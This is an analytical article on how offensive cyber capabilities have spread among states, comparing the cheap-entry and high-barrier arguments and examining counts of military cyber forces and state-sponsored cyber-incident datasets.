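# The spread of offensive cyber capability among states and the barriers that slowed it

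## What an offensive cyber capability is, and why its spread is disputed

An offensive cyber capability is the people, tools and organisation that let an actor enter others' computer systems without permission, to spy or to cause damage. Intelligence agencies have had such capabilities since at least the 1980s. Most armed forces acquired them after 2010, when security researchers discovered Stuxnet, malicious software that had been wrecking centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Dozens of states have since set up a cyber command, a military organisation with authority to direct cyber operations, yet researchers can name only a few states that have done serious damage. Some scholars argue that the means of attack are cheap, so weak states and small groups can already threaten strong states. Others argue that most of the new units cannot do what their governments created them to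 do.

### Spying, damage and the machines involved

Cyber espionage means entering a computer system to copy information, usually in secret. An effect operation aims to disrupt, alter or destroy data, systems or machinery. *Offensive cyber operations* (Skingsley, 2023), a study of nine NATO states for the London institute Chatham House, uses the word "offensive" only for effect operations, not for espionage. Everyday usage is looser, and journalists often write "attack" when they mean the theft of information, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* points out. Nye (2010), in *Cyber Power*, complained that news stories about "millions of attacks" count automated probing and vandalised websites together with operations meant to wreck equipment.

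Cyber espionage and sabotage overlap. Max Smeets, a researcher at ETH Zurich who studies military hacking units, gives examples in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*. A spy service may erase data on its way out to cover its tracks, and a military unit may have to steal information from a network before it can disrupt it. So a state with good cyber spies has already done part of the work of sabotage, though how much remains depends heavily on the target.

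Office networks hold email, invoices and personnel files, and they run on much the same software everywhere. Industrial control systems (also called SCADA or "operational technology" in the literature) are the computers that run physical equipment such as power grids, pipelines and centrifuges. Breaking into an office network requires an understanding of computers, but damaging a power station also requires knowledge of power stations in general and of the targeted one in particular. Smeets therefore expects any team that succeeds to include engineers.

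In headlines, an attack on "critical infrastructure" can mean a break-in to a company's business systems or to the controls of its physical equipment. In 2021 a criminal gang broke into the business systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, including its billing, but never reached the pipeline's controls. The attack required no knowledge of pipelines, yet it led the company to shut its pipeline down, partly because it could no longer bill customers and partly because it feared the malicious software would spread.

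### The stages of an operation

An operation starts with choosing a target and learning which of its machines face the internet, how the owner has configured them, and what security software would raise an alarm. Smeets often cites Rob Joyce, who ran the hacking unit of the US National Security Agency (NSA), for the view that success depends above all on knowing a network better than its owners do.

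The attackers then have to get into the target's systems. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware, and an exploit is the code or method that takes advantage of it. The best-known kind is the zero-day, a vulnerability that the product's maker does not yet know about, or an exploit for one. Smeets (2022), in *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought*, thinks that zero-days get too much attention. Attackers can also use flaws that the maker knows about but has not fixed, or has fixed with an update that the target never installed. Smeets reports that moderately serious flaws in web applications take a little over a month to fix on average, while vendors of industrial control systems take about 150 days, after which the plant still has to install the fix. Often attackers do not need a software flaw, because an employee opens a deceptive email.

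The first foothold rarely gives control of anything important. Attackers usually have to gain administrator privileges and work their way towards the machines they care about. The British agency GCHQ, for example, broke into the Belgian telephone and internet provider Belgacom in stages during 2010 and 2011, getting deeper each time until it reached the core of the network. Throughout, intruders must stay hidden while they send instructions to their software inside the target. A defender who spots the servers they use for this may be able to uncover the whole operation.

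The last stage is the effect. In an espionage operation, this means getting the stolen files out. In an effect operation, it may mean releasing a wiper (malicious software that erases data or makes computers unusable) or interfering with machinery. Teams that need to be sure of the result first rehearse on a cyber range, a simulated network for training and testing. Smeets stresses that operations fail at every stage, for experienced services as well as beginners. When an interviewer asked him what AI would change, he said one has to look at the entire cycle, because attackers and defenders will both use AI at every stage.

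Attribution is the judgement that a particular state or group carried out an operation. Attackers try to make this harder by routing their traffic through third countries. According to Nye, many of the attacks that knocked out Estonian websites in 2007 and Georgian ones in 2008 passed through American servers, and the Russian government seems to have abetted the hackers while keeping its deniability. Governments now attribute major attacks more often than they did then, but no international body rules on whether they are right. Any list of states that hack therefore depends on the judgements of whoever made the attributions.

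### The case that entry is cheap

Nye, a political scientist at Harvard, based his argument on the low price of entry, anonymity, and what he called asymmetries in vulnerability. He drew a contrast with sea power. Carrier groups and submarine fleets cost so much that one country can dominate the oceans, whereas in 2010 anyone could rent a botnet, a network of hijacked computers able to flood a website with traffic, for a few hundred dollars. Nye cites an estimate that the "Love Bug" virus, released by one hacker in the Philippines, did $15 billion of damage. The internet favoured attackers because its designers had put ease of use ahead of security.

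The most interesting part of the argument is the asymmetry between rich and poor states. A rich country runs its banks, hospitals and armed forces on networks, so the wealth that helps protect it in other kinds of conflict also gives an enemy more to attack. A poor and poorly connected state has much less to lose if the rich country retaliates. The weak state does not need to match the NSA to do harm. Kello (2013), in *The Meaning of the Cyber Revolution*, added that much of the new harm falls between war and peace, where security scholars were not looking for it.

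*A Global Policy Perspective on Offensive Cyberspace Operations* (Huskaj, 2025), a brief for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, makes the same case as Nye did fifteen years earlier, with more history to draw on. Huskaj writes that the spread of these operations has "in effect levelled the playing field" between great powers and states such as Iran and North Korea, or even well-organised ransomware gangs, which lock up a victim's data and demand payment. In 2017 North Korea's WannaCry ransomware disrupted health care and transport across Europe. In 2022 Albania suspended diplomatic relations with Iran over Iranian attacks on its government networks.

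If this position is right, capability should spread widely, and wealth should have little effect on who acquires it. Poor states and private groups should often be among the attackers who do serious harm, and the most computerised countries should suffer the most harm. A state that has the means to attack but doesn't would be holding back by choice.

Some of Huskaj's examples are better evidence than others of what weak states can destroy. The SolarWinds intrusion into American networks is of little use here because it was espionage by Russian intelligence. WannaCry is better evidence, since an isolated state, North Korea, did great harm with it. But it earned the North Koreans very little money, as Smeets recounts, and it hit organisations more or less at random, so it doesn't show whether they could have picked their victims.

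Nye wrote that sophisticated operations against targets such as defence communications require large intelligence agencies, and that "power diffusion is not the same as power equalization". He never claimed that all attacks were cheap, and no one in the dispute denies that a teenager can take down a website, so the disagreement is narrower than the slogans suggest.

### The case that serious attacks are hard

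Rid and McBurney gave the earliest careful version of the opposing view in *Cyber-Weapons* (2012), arguing that truly destructive attacks need bespoke and highly complex packages. In a passage that the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes in *On Cyberwar Hype* (2012), they place cyber weapons on a spectrum. Generic tools of low potential sit at one end, which they liken to paintball guns that are easy to buy and alarming mainly at a distance. Weapons comparable to a modern anti-radar missile sit at the other, programmed with intelligence about one specific target. They hypothesize that a more destructive weapon takes more money, intelligence and time to build, and also works against fewer targets. It follows that a black market will go on selling generic tools but is unlikely to sell the most destructive weapons, because a weapon built around one plant is of little use to a buyer who wants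 to attack another. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Cyberpower and International Security* (2012) similarly argued that low-damage tools are cheap and high-damage ones are much less so.

Smeets adds that timing matters, using the analogy of a thief who wants a handbag. Smashing the window of any parked car on a dark, quiet street takes only a hammer. Taking the bag from one particular car while it is moving, at two in the afternoon, takes planning, surveillance and probably accomplices. Suppose, for illustration, that an operation has five stages and a team has an 80 per cent chance of getting through each. It will complete the whole operation about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A criminal who tries a thousand companies and succeeds with one in a hundred still has ten victims, so the 990 failures matter little. Failure matters far more to an officer ordered to silence one air-defence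 site at a set hour.

On this view, money is the least scarce of the things a state needs. The Russian group known as Fancy Bear spent a little over $95,000 on the infrastructure it used against people involved in the 2016 US presidential election, an amount any government could afford. According to Smeets, many governments lack the people and organisation to put such a sum to use. In *No Shortcuts* (2022), his book on military cyber forces, he concludes that the barriers to entry are currently too high for many states.

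If this position is correct, the number of states with cyber commands should grow much faster than the number that use them. Newcomers' attacks should be crude or opportunistic, and sabotage of specific industrial equipment should still come only from states with long-established intelligence services.

Events since 2012 have not entirely supported Rid and McBurney's argument. NotPetya, a highly indiscriminate Russian wiper, spread from Ukraine around the world in 2017 and did billions of dollars of damage. On their spectrum, a weapon that destructive should have had few possible targets. NotPetya required an experienced Russian military unit and attack code leaked from American intelligence, so it hardly shows that anyone can build such a weapon. But it does show that malware can do great damage without precise aim, and much of the argument for high barriers concerns the difficulty of precise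 targeting.

The absence of major cyberattacks does not by itself show that they are difficult. In Lindsay and Kello's *A Cyber Disagreement* (2014), Jon Lindsay reasonably asks where all the major attacks are if the attacker has such an advantage, but he also offers an explanation other than difficulty. A cyber weapon depends on secrecy, so a state that threatens to use one risks revealing what its enemy needs to repair. A surprise attack without military follow-up gains little and may invite retaliation. States may therefore be holding back because these weapons have little political use. For example, the United States drew up a plan, code-named Nitro Zeus, to disable Iranian infrastructure if nuclear negotiations failed, but never carried it out, and inability is a poor explanation for that restraint.

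Smeets's partial answer is that restraint turns into inability over time. Germany and the Netherlands require a parliamentary mandate before their cyber commands may operate, and a unit that may not even spy in peacetime has trouble recruiting, training and keeping good people. Iran and North Korea are harder for either side to explain. Nakayama (2023), reviewing *No Shortcuts*, reports that Smeets counts both among the few states that actively conduct cyber operations, alongside the United States, Russia and China. The high-barrier position predicts such a short list, but Nye would have expected it to include states like Iran and North Korea, which are far weaker than the other three in conventional military terms.

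### Why "how many states have it?" has no single answer

Whether the Netherlands, for example, has an offensive cyber capability depends on what counts as one. It has declared a military programme, and its intelligence service is well respected for its cyber work, but according to Smeets, its Defence Cyber Command has never deployed independently.

States' declarations that they have offensive cyber capabilities are the easiest evidence to count, but also among the easiest to produce. Huskaj notes that Germany confirmed in 2012 that it had such capabilities but said nothing about their use, and according to Smeets, many of the staff in its large cyber command do ordinary IT work. Counting the states that others have caught spying comes closer to measuring skill, since those states have at least broken into a network. But detection is uneven. Western security companies see mostly their clients'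 networks, while Western governments do most of their hacking elsewhere, and a company that discovers a friendly government's counter-terrorism operation may prefer not to publish. A count based on such reports will tend to overstate the share of the West's adversaries.

Some governments buy commercial spyware instead of building their own tools. Companies sell this surveillance software to states, often for use against phones. A police force can use it to read a journalist's messages without employing anyone who can find a vulnerability. Such spyware gives a state a real capability to spy, but no access to the controls of a power grid.

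The strictest test of an offensive cyber capability is whether a state could damage a chosen target on a chosen day, but outsiders have almost no way to apply it. Analysts can make a fair guess at what an air force can do by counting its fighters. Counting hackers is much less useful, because fifty good ones may achieve more than five hundred others, and a team that carried out a remarkable operation may be unable to repeat it ten years later. Even officials with access to secret information disagree. After the American cyber campaign against Islamic State in 2016, the defence secretary, Ash Carter, judged that the military's cyber options had been few and often not very effective, while some of the generals thought the campaign had worked very well.

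## How many states have set up cyber commands, and which ones do

Published counts of the states with a military cyber organisation in 2016 and 2017 range from just over 30 to more than 60. Much of the gap comes from different criteria. Some counts included any state that gave its armed forces a role in cybersecurity, others included only states with a standing unit, and a few included only those whose unit had orders to attack.

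### The first surveys

In 2011 James Lewis and Katrina Timlin, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, surveyed the public documents of 133 states for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research. They found 33 that included cyber warfare in their military planning or organisation. The institute's 2013 *Cyber Index* listed 47 states whose cybersecurity programmes gave the armed forces some role. A state could meet this criterion even if its defence ministry only protected its own email.

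In January 2017 James Clapper, the US director of national intelligence, and two colleagues told a Senate committee that more than 30 countries were developing the means to attack through computer networks. The *Cyber Index* had given a higher figure four years earlier, but it also counted defence, so the difference does not show a decline. The officials did not name the countries, so outsiders cannot check the list.

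### Blessing's count, 2000 to 2018

Blessing (2020), in *The Diffusion of Cyber Forces*, tracked all 172 UN member states with an active military. He defines a cyber force as an active-duty military organisation with the capability and authority to direct strategic operations in computer networks, whether for defence, espionage or attack. To include a force, he required a government source and two other sources that agreed with it. Where governments disclosed too little, he required three different kinds of source, such as news reports, academic work and interviews.

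The definition leaves out civilian intelligence agencies such as the NSA, because they are outside the military chain of command and mainly collect information. It also leaves out reservist-only units, which Estonia and Latvia have, because reservists cannot run operations full time. Military emergency response teams like those of Jordan and Moldova are excluded too, as they find and fix vulnerabilities in their own networks.

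By this definition, seven states had a cyber force in 2000: the United States, Russia, China, Israel, North Korea, Greece and Thailand. The number grew slowly at first, to eight in 2005 and ten in 2007. It then rose faster, to 25 in 2010, 48 in 2015 and 61 in 2018, or 35.5 per cent of the world's militaries.

Western Europe and North America had 20 of the 61, Asia 14, and Eastern Europe and Central Asia 13. Latin America had nine, and Argentina, Brazil and Peru set up the first of them in 2008. Blessing found only three in the Middle East and North Africa (Israel, Iran and Turkey) and only two in sub-Saharan Africa (Nigeria and South Africa).

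Blessing published a shorter version, with a list of countries, in *13th International Conference on Cyber Conflict* (2021), the proceedings of a conference held by NATO's cyber defence centre (CCDCOE) in Tallinn. About four in five NATO members had a cyber force by 2018, compared with about a quarter of other states with armed forces. He suggests that the alliance may be helping its members create these forces, but he also points out that NATO contains a disproportionate number of the world's largest economies. A simple comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

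### How fast the number grew

The share of all militaries with a cyber force rose from 5.8 to 35.5 per cent in the eleven years from 2007, an average of 2.7 percentage points a year (Blessing writes "per cent"). The number of cyber forces grew from 10 to 61, or about 18 per cent a year ((61/10)^(1/11) ≈ 1.18), doubling roughly every four years.

The number of new cyber forces per year stayed almost flat, averaging 5.0 between 2007 and 2010, 4.6 between 2010 and 2015, and 4.3 between 2015 and 2018, while the percentage growth rate fell from about 36 to 14 to 8. One would expect the yearly number to rise if each new force had made the next one easier to found, for example because experienced staff and ready-made tools were spreading. The 18 per cent growth rate is misleading because it suggests such a process. If the yearly number stayed the same after 2018, between 90 and 100 states would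 have a cyber force by the end of 2026, but that is an extrapolation over eight years for which the series has no data.

*Capabilities and Conflict in the Cyber Domain* (Craig, 2020), a doctoral thesis at Cardiff University, provides a second dataset for checking the first. It covers 194 countries from 2000 to 2017 and counts any government organisation that carries out computer network operations for a country's military, excluding emergency response teams and bodies that only make policy or do research.

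| Year | Blessing: cyber forces | Craig: military units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2000 | 7 | 5 |
| 2005 | 8 | 14 |
| 2007 | 10 | 17 |
| 2010 | 25 | 26 |
| 2015 | 48 | 48 |
| 2017 | – | 63 |
| 2018 | 61 | – |

From 2010 the two series agree closely, which is reassuring, though both men worked from public sources and would have missed the same secrets. The figures for earlier years are much less reliable. Craig dates Israel's first unit to about 2002, whereas Blessing counts Unit 8200, an electronic intelligence unit that has existed since the 1950s and later took on network operations. Craig's early figures are also inconsistent, since his yearly series has five units in 2000 but his table of the longest-established units has only three that old. The jump after 2007 therefore looks steeper in Blessing's series than in Craig's, where growth was already under way by 2003.

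Defensive institutions spread much further than military cyber units. In Craig's data, the number of countries with a national emergency response team for computer incidents rose from 12 in 2000 to 129 in 2017. The number with a national cybersecurity strategy rose from one to 131 over the same period. By the end of 2010, only 20 countries had a strategy by Craig's count, and 17 by Kostyuk and Sidorova's (2024). By 2017, about twice as many countries had a response team as had a military unit. Craig thinks this may be because military units cost more, or because many governments see no need for one.

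### Few of the 61 were commands

Most of the 61 organisations that Blessing counted in 2018 were something smaller than a cyber command, although writers often call them that. Blessing ranks each force by its place in the military hierarchy. He calls 23 of them subordinated, meaning that an existing signals, intelligence or other unit had taken on network operations as an extra job. Another 21 were specialised organisations that reported to a larger command. Only 17 were independent and answered directly to the top of the armed forces or the defence ministry.

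Moving up this ladder can take a long time. The first American cyber force, a task force for defending the Pentagon's networks, began work in December 1998 in trailers in a parking lot. The Air Force nearly got sole control of it, which the other services did not want. None of the services would trust such a small organisation to carry out attacks. It was given an offensive mission in 2001, after it had moved to Space Command, and went through several more names and parent organisations before the Pentagon created Cyber Command in 2010. Cyber Command remained part of Strategic Command until May 2018, more than nineteen years after the task force began.

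Other states skipped steps. Of the 17 with an independent command, ten created it directly after their first unit, and three had no cyber force of any kind before it. Blessing also finds no standard design that newcomers copy. Some states put the force under military intelligence, some under a single service such as the army, and some under several services jointly. These arrangements became more varied as more states set up forces.

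Blessing's averages for the time that states spend at each stage need careful interpretation. He reports that states kept their first unit for a little over ten years on average before changing it. Yet more than half of the forces date from after 2010, so most had not existed for ten years when his data end. He also reports that states that went on to enlarge the force took just under five years on average to make it independent. The 17 states that finished the whole process took more than 16 years on average, but that total includes the years before a state had any cyber force. For most states, the count starts in January 2000, when the data begin. A government that decided in 2014 to build an independent command and opened it in 2016 would still be counted as taking 16 years. The American history is therefore better evidence than this average that the work can be slow.

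### Later figures, and how a number drifts

In 2022 Smeets put the number of states with a cyber command at more than 40, which is lower than Blessing's total for 2018. Again, the definition explains most of the difference. Smeets counts only organisations with the authority and mission to disrupt or destroy, so he excludes units that only defend. The lower figure is therefore not evidence that a third of the world's cyber forces closed in those four years.

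The figure of 40 also appears in Huskaj's brief for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, but in a different sense. Huskaj writes that at least 40 states were "able to mount" cyberattacks by 2019, four times as many as in 2011. Help Net Security's report on the brief, *Offensive cyber power is spreading fast and changing global security*, instead describes the 40 states as ones that "were conducting cyberattacks". The dispute over barriers depends on this distinction between having a capability and using it.

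The source of the 40 is unclear, and the fourfold rise is hard to match with any of the counts above. It implies about ten capable states in 2011, when Craig counted 31 military units and Lewis and Timlin counted 33 states with cyber warfare in their plans. Ten is Blessing's figure for 2007. A stricter test of ability could yield ten for 2011, but the same test would have to have been used in 2019, and the brief's wording doesn't show what the test was. The figure shouldn't be used as evidence of how fast capability spreads.

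Blessing's own numbers have been misreported too. The data gives 48 countries in 2015 and 61 in 2018, but a CSO Online passage says that ten countries had "operational cyber commands" in 2007 and 61 had them "just eight years later". This shortens the period of growth by three years and counts every signals unit on the list as a command.

### Which states set them up

In Craig's analysis, a state needs both the opportunity to build a unit, meaning resources, and the willingness, which he expects to come from threats and rivals. He measured opportunity by a country's income per head, its number of software companies, the number of computer science articles its researchers published, and its medals per entry at the international school olympiads in mathematics and programming. For willingness, he counted the country's rivals, noted whether the United States was one of them and whether any rival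 had a cyber unit, and took the average number of cyber incidents the country had suffered over the previous three years.

Taken one at a time, nearly all of these factors are associated with having a military cyber unit. The probability of having a unit was 20 per cent in country-years (one country in one year) with above-average income and 5 per cent in those below the average. It was 15 per cent for countries with at least one rival and 6 per cent for those with none. Among the measures of resources, the widest gap was in computer science, where countries that published an above-average number of articles had a unit 45 per cent of the time and the rest 3 per cent.

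Rich countries also publish more and win more medals, so Craig ran logistic regressions, which estimate how each factor relates to the odds of having a unit while holding the others fixed. Once he controlled for democracy, great-power status and the passage of time, income per head and the size of the software industry no longer had statistically significant effects, but programming skill and computer science knowledge still did. The number of rivals was also significant in all four versions of the model. Its coefficient ranged from 0.77 to 1.02, so each additional rival multiplied the odds of having a unit by about 2.2 to 2.8 (e^0.77 to e^1.02).

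Rivals of the United States were no more likely than other states to have a cyber unit after Craig controlled for the other factors. This counts against the idea that weak states take up hacking chiefly as a cheap way to challenge the strongest one. Having a rival with a cyber unit did not make a state more likely to have one either, so the pattern does not look like a classic arms race. Past attacks mattered only in versions of the analysis that left out programming skill.

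These results fit Smeets's view that money is the least scarce of the things a state needs. They give less support to the case for cheap entry, because poor countries also tend to lack a technically skilled population and cannot quickly buy one. Still, about two-fifths of the country-years with a unit belonged to countries with below-average income, so poverty does not prevent a state from setting one up.

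The olympiad measure is odd, and about a third of the observations lack it because many countries don't take part. The regressions that use it therefore leave out much of the poor world, where the effect of wealth would be easiest to see. Craig's models also predict whether a state has a unit in a given year, so China contributes eighteen observations and a newcomer only one or two. A model of when states found their units would be better suited to explaining why they start one.

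Blessing used survival models, a method that medical researchers apply to the time until a patient dies or recovers. These models estimate the chance that an event happens in the next month, given that it has not happened yet. Here the event is a step in building a cyber force, and the most useful results concern the first step, from no force to some force. Larger militaries took this step sooner. The coefficient on the logarithm of personnel is 0.89, so a military with twice as many soldiers was about 1.9 times as likely to found its first cyber force in any given month (2^0.89 ≈ 1.9). Higher spending per soldier also sped up the first step, as did what Blessing calls latent cyber capacity, an index that combines internet access, secure servers, high-technology exports, patents and scientific articles.

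He simulated two militaries that differed only in their number of soldiers, both in high-spending, technically advanced democracies. After ten years, the one with 750,000 soldiers had about a 50 per cent chance of having introduced a cyber force, and the one with 40,000 had about a 5 per cent chance. After fifteen years, the chances were over 95 per cent and under 30 per cent. Among militaries that do start a cyber force, however, small ones are eventually more likely to reach an independent command, because large ones tend to begin with a small unit and reorganize it repeatedly, as the Americans did.

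Blessing and Craig measured different kinds of danger, so their results seem to disagree. Craig found that rivals matter a great deal, whereas in Blessing's stage-by-stage model neither the number nor the intensity of a country's armed conflicts had a significant effect. Many armed conflicts are wars against rebels at home, and a government fighting rebels has less use for a cyber force than one that expects trouble from a neighbour with extensive computer networks.

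Democracies founded cyber forces sooner in Blessing's models, and the effect is large. Part of it may come from how he collected the data. He looked for government sources first, and democratic governments publish budgets, answer questions in parliament and announce new commands in press releases. An authoritarian government can set up the same unit without announcing it, which makes the unit harder to find and date.

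### Why founding is quick and building is slow

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that how fast a military innovation spreads depends on how much money it takes and how much an organisation has to change to use it. He called this adoption-capacity theory. Aircraft carriers required a lot of money and major organisational change, so very few navies ever mastered them. Suicide bombing costs almost nothing but requires an armed group to reorganise itself around it, and it spread mostly to young groups with little to unlearn. When an innovation is expensive but fits existing habits, rich states adopt it first.

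Cyber forces are hard to place in this scheme because setting one up is a very different task from making it work. Giving a signals battalion responsibility for network operations takes little money and disturbs nobody, so the theory would predict that such units spread fast. An independent command takes people, budgets and authority away from the army, navy and intelligence services, which resist the change. Blessing's dataset roughly fits this pattern, with many small units and few independent commands. He treats the theory as a rival to his own account, in which the size of the military matters most. The two are hard to tell apart in his data, since spending per soldier and technical capacity also matter in his models.

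If sabotage demands as much of an organisation as Smeets claims, far fewer states should be able to carry it out than have cyber units, and some old, rich militaries should do worse at it than younger organisations with fewer habits to change. Counting institutions cannot test these predictions.

### What a place on the list leaves out

How far a country has got in Blessing's process is a poor guide to what its cyber force can do. The country list in the NATO CCDCOE proceedings puts Austria, Ecuador and the Netherlands in the highest category, independent cyber forces. Israel's Unit 8200, North Korea's Unit 121 and Russia's military intelligence directorate are in the lowest, because each sits inside an older intelligence or staff organisation, yet that category includes some of the world's most active attackers. Russian military intelligence was behind NotPetya, while the Dutch command,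 according to Smeets, has never deployed independently.

Capable organisations can also be missing from these counts. The Russian agency behind the SolarWinds intrusion is civilian, so it falls outside Blessing's definition. The United Arab Emirates is not on his list, although it had hired former American intelligence staff to hack for it. Craig did not search intelligence agencies systematically either, because he doubted that they would reveal the relevant units consistently. He argues that the omission matters little because nearly all the leading intelligence powers also have a military unit. That argument is reasonable for a yes-or-no count of large states, but weaker for small states that rely on a security service or contractors.

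Neither dataset measures staff, budgets or skill. Blessing considered using such figures but gave up, because governments report them inconsistently or keep them secret, and because cyber forces, unlike armies, have no clear line between fighters and support staff. Craig could not separate offensive units from defensive ones either. He assumes that most do both, which may be right for the large powers but is doubtful for a unit like Luxembourg's "Army Cyber Cell".

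Craig found that cyber capabilities are associated with more cyberattacks between rival states. So some of the units are more than symbolic, though the hostility that leads a government to found a unit may also lead it to attack, whether or not it has one. Identifying which states conduct operations requires records of them, such as the Council on Foreign Relations' tracker, and judging skill requires expert ratings like those in the Cyber Arms Watch.

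These counts leave out changes in what existing units may do, and some of the most important recent changes have been of this kind. In May 2025 Japan's parliament passed a law that allows the police and the armed forces to break into and disable servers that attackers are using against the country. Germany's interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, has announced plans for similar powers to act against attackers' servers abroad. Both countries were on Blessing's list by 2018, so neither change would add to the total.

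## How many states have been caught running cyber operations

At least 34 states are suspected of having sponsored cyber operations since 2005, according to the *Cyber Operations Tracker*, a public database run by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea account for 77 per cent of the operations in the database. A state is added when someone exposes one of its operations, so the count depends on who is looking and what they choose to publish.

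### Where the figure of 34 comes from

The Council's staff collect reports of hacks from governments, security companies and the press rather than investigating the hacks themselves. They started with older lists, including ones by the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the Russian security company Kaspersky. They include an incident only if the attacker appears to have worked for a state, and they record the suspected sponsor, the victim and the type of operation. They identify the sponsor from the reporting and from whether the attacker's tools and methods fit that state's known habits. The evidence against a suspected sponsor can therefore range from a joint statement by several governments to one company's opinion.

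The tracker opened in 2017 with nearly 200 incidents and 16 states suspected of sponsoring them. The Council's announcement, *CFR Tracker Documents Rise in States Sponsoring Cyberattacks*, named Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Mexico as newcomers. The first quarterly update, *New Entries in the CFR Cyber Operations Tracker*, added Lebanon and Ethiopia and raised the number of states to 18. The Council described the early figures as a rise in states sponsoring attacks, but such a list also grows when more people look for attacks.

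The figure of 34 state sponsors dates from May 2022 or earlier, when *The Cyber Arms Watch*, a survey of national capabilities by the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, cited it. The tracker's front page still showed it in September 2026, beside a sentence about the 76 operations of 2019, although the Council had kept adding entries. Hoaxlines' *CFR Cyber Operations Tracker lists 147 operations for 2022* puts that year's total at nearly twice the 2019 figure, and the 2025 edition of *New Entries in the CFR Cyber Operations Tracker* added incidents that became public between April and June 2024. Probably nobody recalculated the summary, though it is possible that no new sponsor turned up in more than four years. Neither the 34 nor the 77 per cent should be read as a figure for 2026.

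Redoing the count from the underlying records takes some judgement. The Council on Foreign Relations database lists hacking groups as well as incidents, so a simple row count mixes groups with their operations. Some group profiles also name a sponsor but no type of operation.

More recently, Recorded Future's *Cyber on the Geopolitical Battlefield* counted at least twenty groups in thirteen countries, other than the big four, that ran cyber operations in 2025. Recorded Future sells threat intelligence and recommends its own products at the end of the article, so it has a commercial reason to find that threats are spreading. The bigger problem is its definition, which includes countries with active hacktivists (volunteers who hack for a political cause), although the company concedes that the hacktivists' coordination with governments is unclear.

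The article discusses nine of the countries in some detail. It names espionage groups apparently linked to the governments of India, Pakistan, Vietnam, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. For Thailand, Cambodia, Morocco and Algeria, the evidence consists of hacktivists who defaced websites, flooded them with traffic or leaked data. Only the first five countries would count under a standard that requires evidence of a government's own hackers.

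### Espionage, disruption and destruction

Most of the operations that come to light are espionage, including most of those the Council on Foreign Relations recorded for 2019. The Council distinguishes espionage from denial of service (flooding a site or network with traffic), defacement, the publication of stolen information, data destruction and physical sabotage. However, its summary does not divide the 34 states by type of operation, so a state that once read a dissident's email counts the same as one that has blacked out a city.

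The Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset is better for separating spying from damage. Ryan Maness, Brandon Valeriano and three colleagues describe its second version in the Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*. The dataset covers only pairs of states ("dyads") with an active rivalry, such as India and Pakistan. The team collected a news article and a technical report for each incident, treated a campaign of many break-ins as one incident, and left out crime.

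The second version lists 433 incidents from 2000 to 2020. Espionage accounts for 61 per cent and simple disruption, such as defacing a website, for 28 per cent. The team calls the remaining 10.7 per cent, or about 46 incidents in 21 years, degradation, meaning damage to a network or its functions. The team also rated severity from one (probing a network) to ten (mass death). A few incidents reached five or six, and none went higher.

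A Cato Institute paper used an earlier version of the dataset, with 272 operations from 2000 to 2016, of which 14.76 per cent, or about 40, were degradations. The later version has about 160 more incidents but only about six more degradations. The second figure is rough because the team rebuilt the data between versions and may have recategorised some incidents. Still, nearly all of the growth seems to have come from spying and minor disruption.

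China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and the United States are the most active states in the dataset. The published summary does not give the number of states in each category. The data covers only rivals, which leaves out some spying. For example, it would exclude GCHQ's break-in at Belgacom because Britain and Belgium are not rivals.

The European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), a research project led by Heidelberg University, is the best source for a breakdown by state. Its staff check more than 220 sources daily and code each incident on 60 variables. EuRepoC's *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents* contains 3,416 incidents that began between 2000 and 2024. Unlike the other two datasets, it includes many attacks by criminals and activists, so its totals don't measure state activity alone. *2023 Cyber Activity Balance* (Bund, Zettl-Schabath and colleagues, 2024) separates out the operations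 by states and groups affiliated with them, and lists the six most active countries by type of operation.

| State | All operations | Break-in, no known misuse | Data theft | Theft and publication | Disruption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North Korea | 41 | 23 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| China | 38 | 22 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Iran | 34 | 19 | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| Russia | 32 | 6 | 14 | 2 | 10 |
| Ukraine | 13 | 0 | 2 | 9 | 5 |
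| United States | 5 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

One operation can fall under several types. All six countries stole data and five caused disruption, though disruption occurred in only 27 of the 163 operations. Fewer than five states destroyed anything, because "disruption" includes both a Russian wiper and a flood of traffic that takes down a website for an afternoon. The FBI carried out four of the five American operations as part of its campaigns to shut down hackers' networks.

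China was linked to 22 break-ins with no further reported harm and to no recorded disruption. Bund and colleagues connect this pattern to China's practice of gaining access to important networks in advance so that it can sabotage them if a conflict escalates. They may well be right, but ordinary espionage would produce the same pattern if investigators found the intruder but could not tell what had been taken.

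*Cyber Conflict Briefing* (Zettl-Schabath, Rottinger and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest figures, which cover the second quarter of 2026. EuRepoC added 162 operations by attackers of all kinds, about 56 per cent of which had been attributed. The suspected attackers came from only seven named countries: the big four, Belarus, the Philippines and Vietnam. Iran, which was in conflict with the United States, Israel and the Gulf states, led for the first time, with thirteen incidents. One group, Handala Hack, accounted for more than half of the incidents that EuRepoC traced to the Iranian government.

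Of the 162 operations, 62 per cent involved data theft and 36 per cent disruption, but those shares are a poor guide to what states do because ransomware gangs contribute to both. Comparing totals over time is also risky because EuRepoC began systematically recording attacks on critical infrastructure in March 2023, which by itself raised the totals (Bund, Rottinger and Zettl-Schabath, 2025, *Cyber Conflict Briefing*).

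### Who does the catching

The Council on Foreign Relations acknowledges that its tracker over-reports incidents in countries where English is widely spoken or that have English-language media. Most of the victims it identifies are in the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and India. Harry, Entrikin and Lucyshyn's *The University of Maryland's Cyber Events Database 2.0* suggests how much language matters. Until the end of 2024, they found incidents mainly through a selected list of news outlets, specialist blogs and leak sites. In 2025 they added a service that monitors news in more than 65 languages, and the American share of recorded events fell from 48.8 per cent to 36.9 per cent.

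The comparison was not controlled, because the two figures cover different years, and criminals were responsible for about three-quarters of the events. But the authors think better coverage is the likelier explanation, and a twelve-point drop is large for a change in sources. A government that hacks only its neighbours, in a region whose newspapers few Western researchers read, has a good chance of staying off every list.

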